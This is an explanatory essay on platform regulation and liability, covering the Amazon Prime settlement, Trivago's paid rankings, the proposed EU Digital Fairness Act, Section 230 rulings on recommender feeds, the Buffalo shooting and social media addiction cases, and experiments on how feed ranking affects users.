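The settlement requires Amazon to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon must also give people a clear button for declining Prime, and may no longer label that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Customers must be able to cancel by the same method they used to sign up, without difficulty, cost or delay.

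A low place in a list and an extra cancellation screen both influence people by adding effort. But someone trying to cancel has already decided, and Amazon can remove the extra screens without putting anyone else at a disadvantage. In a list of hotels, as on a reservation screen, some option has to come last. A regulator can therefore require that cancelling be as easy as signing up, but it has no equally simple standard for a fair list.

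A site can combine the two. Trivago's minimum fee kept some offers off the page altogether, so users could not find them by scrolling.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. However, the ban does not cover practices that fall under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law, and it applies only to online platforms, not to other traders. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would fill this gap.

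According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would include a blacklist of deceptive designs, which the Commission could extend without new legislation. The proposal would ban practices such as falsely claiming that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). For widespread infringements, the Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

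The act would also repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and re-enact its substance as a directly applicable regulation. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and its rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see valuable ideas in the proposal but have doubts about its scope and coherence. They leave its effect on AI agents for later analysis.

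The proposed ban also covers designs likely to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". A court would probably have to limit this, much as the current directive does, to practices that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. If any change in what people choose counted as distortion, every ranked list would break the rule, since even Expedia's shuffled lists affected what people clicked.

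### Does telling people help?

Until October 2017, Trivago told its users nothing about the fees. It then added an information button, and users who hovered over it could read that the ranking took into account, among other things, "the level of compensation provided by the booking sites". In July 2018 it published a page about its algorithm, and in April 2019 it put the words "How payments to us affect ranking" beside the button.

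The Federal Court of Australia nevertheless found that the green offer remained misleading until September 2019. The judge said that some users might never hover over the button, and called the early notices "opaque". The notices did not make clear that Trivago received the compensation, or how much it counted in choosing the top offer.

From December 2017, the "More Deals" button also showed, in small black type, the lowest price among the offers behind it. The judge thought some users, perhaps many, would miss this price, and others would notice it but still assume the more expensive green offer was better in some other way.

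These notices were poor, and a plain one might have done more. But Ursu's findings suggest that any notice would have a limited effect. A notice can correct a false belief about why an offer is on top without making the other offers easier to inspect. If people click near the top mainly because looking further takes effort, much of the position effect should remain.

Suppose 60 out of 100 users take the top offer, 45 because they don't look any further and 15 because they think the site recommends it. A clear notice should make the 15 reconsider. It may also prompt some of the 45 to compare prices, but the rest will still take the top offer.

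An experiment could test this by randomising which offer is on top and whether users see a clear notice that the site earns more from it. If the position effect is about as large with the notice as without it, disclosure has informed people without changing what they do. Trivago's own figures are not enough to answer the question, because the notices, the layout and the advertising all changed during the same three years.

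If the effect does persist, a regulator who wants customers to pay less would do better to make comparison easier. Trivago could have shown the lowest price next to the top offer, in the same large green type. In the invented example, the customer would see $180 and $170 side by side for the same room, and could choose between them without knowing about the fees.

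## TikTok's For You page and immunity for other people's content

Unlike Expedia's hotel search, TikTok's main screen, the For You page, plays videos that the user did not ask for. Other people make the videos, but TikTok uses a recommender system to choose which ones each user sees, based on the user's age, other demographic details, past behaviour in the app and other data.

Nylah Anderson was ten when her For You page showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encourages viewers to film themselves being choked until they pass out. She tried it and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok for negligence and for supplying a defective product. The complaint alleges that TikTok knew the challenge was spreading, that its system was showing it to children and that several had already died. A trial court dismissed the case in 2022 because of Section 230. In August 2024 the federal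 appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, revived most of it in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (Shwartz, 2024). At that stage judges must assume the allegations are true.

### What Congress wrote in 1996

Section 230 began as an amendment to the Communications Decency Act, which Congress meant mainly to protect children from obscene and harmful material online. It became law nine months after the Prodigy ruling.

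The section also protects a service that removes or restricts material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. This protection and the immunity for information that someone else provided both override conflicting state law.

Appeals judges in California apply the immunity when three conditions are met, as set out in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson and Berzon, 2026). The defendant must run an interactive computer service, the plaintiff must be trying to treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. Nobody disputes that TikTok and Facebook meet the first condition, so the dispute over recommendations is about the other two. A plaintiff can argue that recommending a post is not publishing, or that the recommendation is the platform's own information. The Third Circuit judges used both arguments,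 in separate opinions.

### A recommendation as TikTok's own speech

In the majority opinion, Judge Shwartz relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court's decision earlier that summer on the Texas social media law and a similar one from Florida. The Supreme Court reasoned that a platform makes its own "expressive product" when it applies its standards to decide what a feed includes and in what order. This holds even if other people wrote every post and software does the sorting.

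Shwartz wrote that if curating a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, "it follows" that it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. Section 230 immunity covers only information that someone else provided, and Anderson was suing over TikTok's recommendation, so the immunity did not apply. TikTok had made this conclusion easier to reach by conceding that the complaint described an algorithm "indistinguishable" from those in *Moody*.

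The ruling left open whether TikTok would be immune if Nylah had found the video through the search box. The majority thought TikTok might then have looked more like a place that stores other people's content. The judges also sent any claim over merely hosting the videos back to the trial court. Even without immunity, TikTok is liable only if Anderson proves negligence or a defect, and that it caused the death. TikTok gave up its appeal to the Supreme Court, according to *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* on Eric Goldman's blog.

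The step introduced by "it follows" is doubtful. *Moody* was about whether a state may interfere with a platform's selection, whereas immunity under the statute depends on who provided the information that a plaintiff is suing over. If a bookseller fills the shop window with a mushroom guide that wrongly calls a poisonous species edible, the display is the bookseller's own expression, but the author still provided the false information.

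### Hosting and knowing distribution

Judge Matey agreed that Anderson could sue, but thought the majority had confused two legal meanings of "speech". Matey's separate opinion in *Anderson* starts from the older law on carriers and distributors. A telegraph operator who transmits "John is a crook" has no way of knowing that John is honest, so courts rarely held telegraph companies liable for messages, though they could if the company knew a message was harmful.

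The judges in the CompuServe and Prodigy cases drew a similar line between distributors and publishers. Matey reads Section 230 as a response to the Prodigy ruling. In his view, Congress used "publisher" in the sense the two courts had just given it, so it removed a publisher's automatic liability but kept a distributor's liability, which depends on what the distributor knows.

On this reading, Anderson can sue TikTok for continuing to distribute the videos and recommending them to Nylah after it learned that children were dying, but not for merely hosting them.

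The two lines of reasoning lead to different results in other cases. If a child had found a Blackout video by searching, a week after TikTok learned of the deaths, Matey would let the parents sue, while the majority might not. If the For You page had recommended a dangerous video that nobody at TikTok knew about, TikTok would lose its immunity under the majority's reasoning, but Matey's conclusion covers only videos that TikTok knew were harmful.

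### Courts that call it publishing

Most appeals courts had reached the opposite conclusion. The 1997 decision in *Zeran* extended the immunity to services that had received complaints, and barred suits over what the judges called "traditional editorial functions", for example when a service chooses to run a post, delay it, edit it or take it down. Deciding how prominently to show a post looks like a similar function.

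In *Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, considered a flat-sharing site that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, allegedly in breach of housing discrimination law. Under the court's "material contribution" test, a site becomes a co-author of content and loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court found that the compulsory questions could meet this test but an empty box for additional comments could not, even if some users typed discriminatory remarks into it.

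A recommender system usually passes this test, because recommending a video does not make the video itself more dangerous. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook had helped the group by suggesting its content and connecting its supporters. The Second Circuit held that "merely arranging and displaying others' content" by algorithm did not make Facebook the content's developer. Judge Katzmann, dissenting in part, thought that when Facebook introduced users to people and groups, it did more than publish and sent a message of its own.

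*M.P. v. Meta* came after *Anderson*. The plaintiff was a child of Reverend Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people whom Dylann Roof murdered at a church in Charleston in 2015. The child was present at the shooting (Fourth Circuit, 2025). The suit alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise Roof. Judge Keenan wrote that the claims attacked how the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content", and that they therefore treated Facebook as a publisher (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child*, 2025). The court also found that the complaint failed under South Carolina law, as Meta (2025) pointed out when it urged the Supreme Court not to take the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*, 2025).

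### Three judges against their own precedent

The Ninth Circuit decided *Doe v. Meta* on 28 April 2026. The plaintiffs, members of Myanmar's Rohingya minority, sought at least $150 billion from Meta. They alleged that Facebook's 2009 algorithm had boosted hateful posts because people reacted to them more, and that these reactions encouraged users to write more such posts. The judges gave the example of a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story gets more comments, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user learns to stop posting recipes.

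The plaintiffs called this a design defect, but the harm came from what the posts said. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, matching users with content is publishing, even if they did not request it. The judges contrasted the case with an earlier suit against Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, because speeding to use that filter was dangerous regardless of what anyone posted. Facebook also had not contributed materially to the posts. It gave users something like blank text boxes, and the plaintiffs did not plausibly allege that its algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts.

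All three judges then said the precedent had gone too far. In a concurrence that Judge Fletcher joined, Judge Berzon argued that a service that recommends content acts more like "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter" than a publisher, and that each suggestion carries the service's own message. Berzon would follow *Anderson*. Judge Nelson also thought *Moody* undermined the immunity for recommendations, but preferred to wait for a case about a personalised algorithm, which is further from traditional publishing. Berzon saw no such difference, and noted that the complaint alleged some personalised recommendations. The two tests would give similar but not identical results (Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*).

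The weak step in *Anderson* is the inference that a feed is first-party content under Section 230 because it is speech under the First Amendment. These are separate questions, and Nelson wrote that the court had "never squared that circle".

Two of the plaintiffs have asked the full court to rehear the case. Meta opposed the request in June, according to *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026).

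### Does the exception swallow the rule?

The main objection to *Anderson* is that choosing what to show is part of publishing. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, says "Publishing is never passive!" Calvert (2026) adds in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that platforms need algorithms to publish at their scale. If selecting posts turns them into the platform's own speech, the immunity protects little more than storing them.

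Section 230's history strengthens this objection. Under the majority's reasoning in *Anderson*, a service that screens posts by its own standards, as Prodigy did, is expressing itself and so loses its immunity for what it shows. Prodigy might therefore lose again. Section 230's second protection would not help, because it covers what a service takes down, and Prodigy was sued over posts it had left up.

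The majority answers that hosting and search may remain immune. That is hard to reconcile with *Moody*, since a search engine also selects and orders results, as the Ohio judges stressed in the Google case.

Berzon offers a better answer, under which a service could keep its immunity for deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter a post, but lose it for promoting the post to particular people. Prodigy would then be protected. A newspaper editor also chooses a front page, but prints the same one for every reader, whereas TikTok makes a page for one child. Calvert objects that this ties a law about changing technology to past publishing practices. The objection has some force, though judges normally read a statute's words in the sense they had when the legislature enacted them.

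Supporters can also reply that a platform without immunity may still win. Nelson expected the Rohingya's product claims to fail even without immunity, because Facebook is probably not a "product" in the legal sense. But much of immunity's value is that it can end a case early. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's appeals against rulings that had denied it immunity (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). A platform that loses the immunity argument at the start will usually have to defend the whole case before it can appeal, which would burden small services more than TikTok.

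### What *Moody* left open

In a footnote, the *Moody* majority declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards. Justice Barrett wondered separately whether a platform expresses anything when its software shows people whatever it predicts they will like. Because of TikTok's concession, the Third Circuit did not have to decide this question.

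A California law, SB 976, forbids platforms from giving users they know to be minors a feed that selects or orders posts using information about them, unless a parent consents. Minors may still search, and see posts from creators they have asked to see. A trade association challenged the law first, but the Ninth Circuit held in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025) that judges would have to examine each platform's feed separately. Meta, TikTok and Google then filed their own suits.

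On 5 August 2026 Judge Davila refused to block the law. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) found that the companies had not shown their personalised feeds to be expressive. Each company had described its message as, roughly, "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that the companies never decide what is interesting. In his view, their software only scores videos by the user's predicted reactions, which makes the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

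The companies argued that personalisation cannot be separated from content moderation, which *Moody* protects. Davila treated them as two stages. First, a company filters out whatever breaks its rules. People wrote those rules, and a company that bans hate speech conveys that hate speech is bad. The software then ranks what remains for each user. If it fills someone's feed with cat videos, that does not show that anyone running the company likes cats. SB 976 does not regulate the first stage, and the feed as a whole is not expressive just because that stage is.

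The privacy group EPIC (2026), which had filed a brief supporting the law, welcomed the decision and described engagement-maximising features as a choice made without regard to content. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) complains that the First Amendment now protects platforms when they block speech but not when they recommend it.

The feed is unlike a mirror in that its order also depends on what the company wants. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking video A and a 30 percent chance of finishing it. For video B, the chances are 4 and 60 percent. A platform that values a like ten times as much as a completed view gives A 130 points and B 100. A platform that values them equally gives A 40 and B 64. The same user with the same history would therefore see A first on one platform and B first on the other.

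This shows that the company makes a choice, but not that the choice expresses anything. The shop that sorts heaters by commission also makes a choice, and few people would call the result an opinion about heaters. Davila's distinction seems sound for a score built only from predicted reactions. YouTube, however, told the court that its system aims to show videos that are "relevant, enjoyable, and valuable" to a user. The distinction is harder to apply there, because a company that tries to estimate value may be judging content.

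The decision is preliminary, and Davila acknowledged that further evidence could change the result. The companies have appealed. On 21 August the judge declined to suspend the law during the appeal (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026), and in September the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to suspend it (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

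### Speech, publishing or conduct

TikTok has now lost twice over its For You page. The Third Circuit treated the page as TikTok's own speech and denied the company immunity, while Davila's court treated it as something other than speech and denied the company constitutional protection. The rulings do not strictly contradict each other, since one rests on a concession about the whole algorithm and the other on evidence about a single stage of it. But a feed's legal treatment depends on how a court classifies it.

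| If the feed counts as | May a state restrict it? | Does Section 230 block a suit over a recommended post? | Who takes this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own speech | Only within First Amendment limits | No | Shwartz, Berzon |
| Publication of other people's speech | A separate constitutional question | Yes | Fourth Circuit, the *Doe v. Meta* opinion |
| Conduct that expresses nothing | Yes, as far as free speech is concerned | Unsettled | Davila |

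The last row is unsettled because Davila did not discuss Section 230. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (Crowell, 2026) that a feed that only mirrors users' content should keep the immunity, but that features that generate new content risk losing both protections. One could equally argue that software that makes no editorial decision is not publishing, and so cannot claim a publisher's immunity.

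Using a single label for a feed under both doctrines would make them consistent, but it would give platforms a bad incentive. A feed that counted as the platform's speech would have constitutional protection but no immunity, and any other feed would have immunity but no constitutional protection. This would answer the complaint that platforms call a feed their own when they want rights and other people's when someone sues. But a company that removed some dangerous videos by its own standards could be sued over the ones it missed, while a company that ranked purely by predicted reactions would be immune for all of them. Congress passed Section 230 to get rid of roughly that incentive.

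Calvert prefers to treat the constitutional right and the statutory immunity as separate areas of law. The selection of poems in an anthology expresses the editor's taste, but the poems are still the poets' work, and Congress is free to immunise the editor for what they wrote. A feed can likewise be both a platform's own speech and a publication of other people's information. On this account, only the majority's inference in *Anderson* must be rejected. *Moody*, *Force*, *M.P.* and *Doe* can all stand, and so can the California ruling, because a business can lack a speaker's rights and still escape liability for what it carries, as a telephone company does.

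If choosing posts for a user is publishing, then California's SB 976 penalises publishers and may conflict with Section 230, which overrides conflicting state law. The Snapchat case suggests SB 976 could avoid this conflict, because it applies whatever the posts say, just as the speed filter was dangerous whatever anyone posted. The lawsuits over social media addiction also distinguish a platform's design from what its users post.

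It does not rescue Anderson's claim, which depends on content as well as targeting. Nylah would not have been harmed if TikTok had recommended a cat video instead, or if the Blackout video had never reached her. The judges in *Doe* would treat recommending the video as publishing and inquire no further, whereas Matey would ask what TikTok knew. Both positions are compatible with *Moody* because they differ only over what "publisher" meant in 1996, which *Moody* does not address.

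The history supports Matey, since Congress was reacting to two cases that depended on the difference between publishers and distributors. The best opposing argument is still the one from *Zeran*, that a service liable for whatever it knows about will delete anything that attracts a complaint. This is a serious problem for hosting, but a smaller one for recommendation. A platform that receives a complaint can stop recommending a video while it investigates, but still let people find it by searching. If the complaint turns out to be false, the uploader has lost some viewers for a few days.

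## The Buffalo and social media addiction cases: feed design as a cause of harm

Even if TikTok has no immunity, Tawainna Anderson must still prove that its recommendation caused her daughter's death. Two decisions in 2026 show how much causation can depend on who was hurt. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman through the design of their apps. In November, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that a similar complaint about design could not connect the companies to a mass shooting by one of their users.

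### What the Buffalo families alleged

On 14 May 2022, 18-year-old Payton Gendron killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a Tops supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Gendron later told a court that he "believed what I read online and acted out of hate" (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit, Snap and several other companies for negligence and supplying defective products. Gupta Wessler's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants Kimberly J. Salter, et al* (2026) compares the apps to slot machines, which use unpredictable rewards to keep people playing. It describes notifications that make sense only once the user opens the app, autoplay and infinite scroll that load the next item before the user has decided to continue, and obstacles to deleting an account. It also describes a personalised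 algorithm that picks posts to maximise screen time and learns from the user's reactions what to pick next. According to the plaintiffs, these features addicted Gendron, isolated him and finally drove him to violence. In his diary, he called himself "a literal addict to my phone".

The plaintiffs argued that the gunman's addiction to social media led to the shooting, whatever he had been reading. This version of the claim had the best chance of surviving a Section 230 defence, because it did not blame the companies for anything their users had written. But it could not explain why he drove to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood, even if sleepless nights on a phone might help to explain a teenager's breakdown. The plaintiffs needed the racist posts to explain his choice of target.

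A trial judge let the claims proceed. In 2025 an intermediate appeals court dismissed them by three votes to two. The majority reasoned, in what it called a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition, that either Section 230 or the First Amendment must protect the companies.

### When another person's act breaks the chain

A defendant's conduct can be a proximate cause of harm even when another person's act comes between the two. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a New York contractor had left a roadside excavation without a proper barrier. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure, crashed into the site and threw a worker into the air, and boiling enamel set the worker alight. The Court of Appeals allowed a jury to hold the contractor responsible even though nobody could have predicted those details, because a car entering the site was exactly the risk that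 a barrier should guard against.

A crime by someone else does not always break the chain of causation. In *Nallan v. Helmsley-Spear* (1980), a gunman shot a visitor in the lobby of a Manhattan office building while the attendant was away from his post. The building had a long record of crime, and the court held that a jury could find the owner liable. An intervening act breaks the chain only if it is extraordinary, unforeseeable or independent of what the defendant did wrong.

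On 23 November 2026 the Court of Appeals ruled for the social media companies by four votes to three. The unsigned majority opinion is only six paragraphs long (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). The complaints against Discord, Twitch and 4chan failed because they did not identify which features of those services were addictive, and the dissenters agreed. The majority assumed that the allegations against Meta, Google and Reddit were true, but still found that the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms. It held that Gendron's acts were extraordinary enough to break the causal chain "as a matter of law", so no jury will consider the question.

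This let the majority avoid deciding whether Section 230 protects those companies, or whether a feed is their own speech. A footnote further limits the conclusion to the "unusual facts of this case", in which the features allegedly harmed the shooter and he then harmed the plaintiffs. Goldman suspects that the majority added the footnote to get Judge Halligan's vote.

Halligan gave fuller reasons in her concurrence. Gendron had planned the attack painstakingly, and she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. She reasoned that if a correlation between social media use and a harmful act were enough, companies could be liable for almost anything their users did. The plaintiffs also accepted that content was a necessary link in the causal chain.

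But Halligan thought that the plaintiffs had properly alleged "tortiously designed addictive products", meaning ones designed wrongfully enough to support a lawsuit. She had "little doubt" that a young user could allege a sufficient connection between a platform's design and harm to the user's own mental health. The three dissenters agreed with her about the design. So although the companies won the case, four of the seven judges accepted that part of the complaint.

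Judge Rivera, writing for the dissenters, wanted a jury to decide whether mass shootings are now common enough to have put the companies on notice, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026).

Much depends on how one describes the event that the companies had to foresee. No engineer at YouTube could have foreseen this particular attack, but *Derdiarian* did not require them to. It is fairly predictable that some young man in the United States who spends most of his life online will commit a mass shooting, but it does not follow that he will do so because of autoplay. An owner posts an attendant in a lobby partly to keep out intruders, while a limit on scrolling is meant to protect the person who scrolls. That difference supports the majority's result. Rivera's position is stronger on timing, because the court ended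 the case before the plaintiffs could use the companies' internal research to show what the companies had foreseen.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, whom court papers call K.G.M., was 20 when her trial began. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said compulsive use had contributed to her depression and poor body image. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, visible "like" counts and filters that alter faces. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

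On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms, had failed to warn of the danger, and had been a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Campaigners welcomed the verdict in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

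In California law, a "substantial factor" contributes more than trivially to the harm. It need not be the only cause or even the largest. This mattered because Meta blamed the plaintiff's difficulties on her home life. In *addiction*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Bode also point to the evidence of family trauma. The jurors could believe all of this evidence and still find that the apps had made her difficulties worse.

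In the addiction case, no third person's crime contributed to the injury, and the dispute was over whether the platform's design or its content was to blame. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for what the posts and videos contained, but Meta argued after the verdict that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's content and not to its platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) similarly accuses plaintiffs' lawyers of relabelling editorial decisions as product defects. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed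 in July.

Meta is right that nobody would scroll all night through a feed with no content, but content is only one of several necessary causes. A better test than removing the content is to keep the videos the same and change the feature. Suppose a girl with the same videos available would put her phone down at eleven with autoplay off, but watches until two with it on. Autoplay then caused her to lose three hours of sleep, regardless of who made the videos.

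The test works well for autoplay, late-night notifications and face filters, but badly for the ranking algorithm, because changing the ranking also changes which videos users see. If the girl sleeps better after the platform stops recommending dieting clips, it is hard to say whether the design or the clips had kept her awake. Her lawyers would call the recommendations design and Meta would call them publishing, both accurately.

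Courts disagree about which design features Section 230 protects. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal addiction suits, held in 2023 that it blocks claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote compulsive use. She allowed claims over weak parental controls, missing age checks and obstacles to deleting an account. The state judge in Los Angeles also let jurors hear about endless scrolling, reasoning that it allegedly hooks people whatever they are watching.

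### The Ninth Circuit and the mass litigation

There were about 2,400 federal suits in August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026). Meta and TikTok wanted the appeals court to decide their Section 230 defence before any trial. The Ninth Circuit refused in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), basing its decision on a distinction between two kinds of protection.

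The judges treated Section 230 as a defence to liability rather than an immunity from suit, although they had often called it "immunity". An immunity from suit is a right not to face a trial, so courts allow an appeal before trial, when the right can still be protected. A defence to liability is a reason the defendant should not lose, and a court can still give effect to it after trial by reversing the judgment. Meta relied on the statute's words "No cause of action may be brought", but the court read them as only overriding inconsistent state law. Congress has promised freedom from trial in plain terms in other statutes, including one that spares certain defendants the "cost, burden, and risk" of a trial.

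The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers addictive design. It noted that Gonzalez Rogers had already used the section to narrow the claims considerably and had let the failure-to-warn claims continue only "for now".

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that smaller services may delete users' posts to avoid litigation that only a company like Meta can afford. The worry is reasonable but a little overstated, because a trial judge can still dismiss a hopeless case at the start. If the judge wrongly refuses to dismiss a case, however, the service can no longer get that mistake corrected quickly.

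The 2026 trials have produced large sums but few rulings on causation. A group of states went to trial against Meta in August. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the company settled before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify. Stanciuc puts Meta's total bill in New Mexico at almost $950 million, made up of a $375 million verdict in March and a $567 million youth mental health fund that a judge ordered in August.

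Two teenagers' suits ended without a verdict. One teenager dropped his case in July, shortly before trial. According to Masnick and Bode, he had just had to disclose that he had asked ChatGPT about his father's remark that the case would make him a million dollars. Meta settled with the other teenager in October, during the trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A settlement reflects what a company fears a jury might do, so it is poor evidence of whether its feed caused harm. The Los Angeles appeal gives judges a better opportunity to review a finding of causation.

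The first trials of school districts' claims are due in February 2027. These claims fall between the Buffalo and Los Angeles cases. A school that has to hire counsellors is harmed through its students, much as the Buffalo victims were harmed through Gendron. But distressed students are a far more predictable result of compulsive phone use than a massacre is, and the school bears the cost even if no student commits a crime.

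### Recommending as help to terrorists

The US Supreme Court had considered liability for harm done by another person in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017, and the Islamic State group (ISIS) claimed responsibility for the attack. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that makes a person liable for "knowingly providing substantial assistance" to an act of international terrorism. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their services to recruit and raise money, removed too little of its material, and recommended that material to people likely to be interested.

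The Court rejected the claim unanimously. Justice Thomas's opinion treats aiding and abetting as taking part in a wrong with some intention that it succeed. The companies had set up services open to everybody, and ISIS had used them as it might have used e-mail or mobile phones. The recommendation algorithms did not change this, since they appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and matched ISIS videos with likely viewers just as they matched cookery videos. The remaining complaint was that the companies knew about wrongdoing and did too little to stop it, which is not normally aiding and abetting unless some separate duty requires a company to act. The plaintiffs had also not shown that the Reina gunman used any of the platforms in connection with the attack.

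Under the opinion, a platform could perhaps have been culpable if it had "consciously and selectively" promoted a particular terrorist group's content, as could a business that supplied an ordinary service in an unusual way. Thomas cited a 1943 case about a drug company that sold morphine by post to a small-town doctor in amounts far beyond any normal medical need. For a feed, the clearest equivalent would be an engineer who doubles the score of every ISIS video. If the same videos rise only because many people watch them, the company has not selected them in that sense, even if its staff know it is happening.

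*Taamneh* does not decide the design cases, because a company can be negligent without meaning to help anyone do wrong, just as a builder can forget a barrier without wanting the worker to burn. The plaintiffs in Buffalo and Los Angeles even stressed that the features work the same way whatever the posts say, which is close to the fact that protected the companies from liability in *Taamneh*. Treating all content alike is good evidence that a company did not mean to assist ISIS, but it does not show that the product is safe for a ten-year-old.

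### What experiments show about feeds

A trial examines one person's history, but researchers have tried to measure how feeds affect people in general, mostly their politics. They randomly changed some participants' feeds and compared those participants with the rest.

The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a newest-first feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platform and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and hostility to the other party did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut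 posts from like-minded sources by about a third for about 23,000 Facebook users and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

These results don't settle whether feeds are politically harmless, though some people took them to. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the algorithm differed somewhat from its usual one. Most participants had also used the ranked feed for years before it was switched off.

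Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found that feed ranking had effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign that did not need the company's permission. A browser extension intercepted the feed as it loaded and used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, including support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and up for others.

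Participants rated the opposing political party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more became about two points colder. According to the study, the American average changes by about that much in roughly three years. The shift is small for one person, but the experiment lasted only ten days, and nobody yet knows whether the effect would grow, level off or fade over a year.

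Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the newest-first to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved to the right on several issues. They became about 5 percentage points more likely to put Republican priorities such as crime and immigration first, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party allegiance and feelings about the other party did not detectably change.

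Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The algorithm had shown people more posts by conservative activists, and people who had started following those activists still followed them after returning to the newest-first feed. This may partly explain the null results from 2020, since an experiment that removes a ranking can miss the effects the ranking has already had. Those effects might also remain if a court ordered a platform to change its feed.

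None of these experiments measured addiction or violence. The closest evidence on mental health comes from paying people to stay off social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) studied about 35,000 users before the 2020 election. Those who left Facebook for six weeks reported being happier and less anxious or depressed than those who left for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the group to just above the 52nd percentile. For Instagram, the average improvement was 0.04, but it was about 0.11 among women aged 18 to 24. The participants were adults, and leaving an app removes friends and content as well as autoplay, so the study provides little evidence about whether any one feature harmed a particular child.

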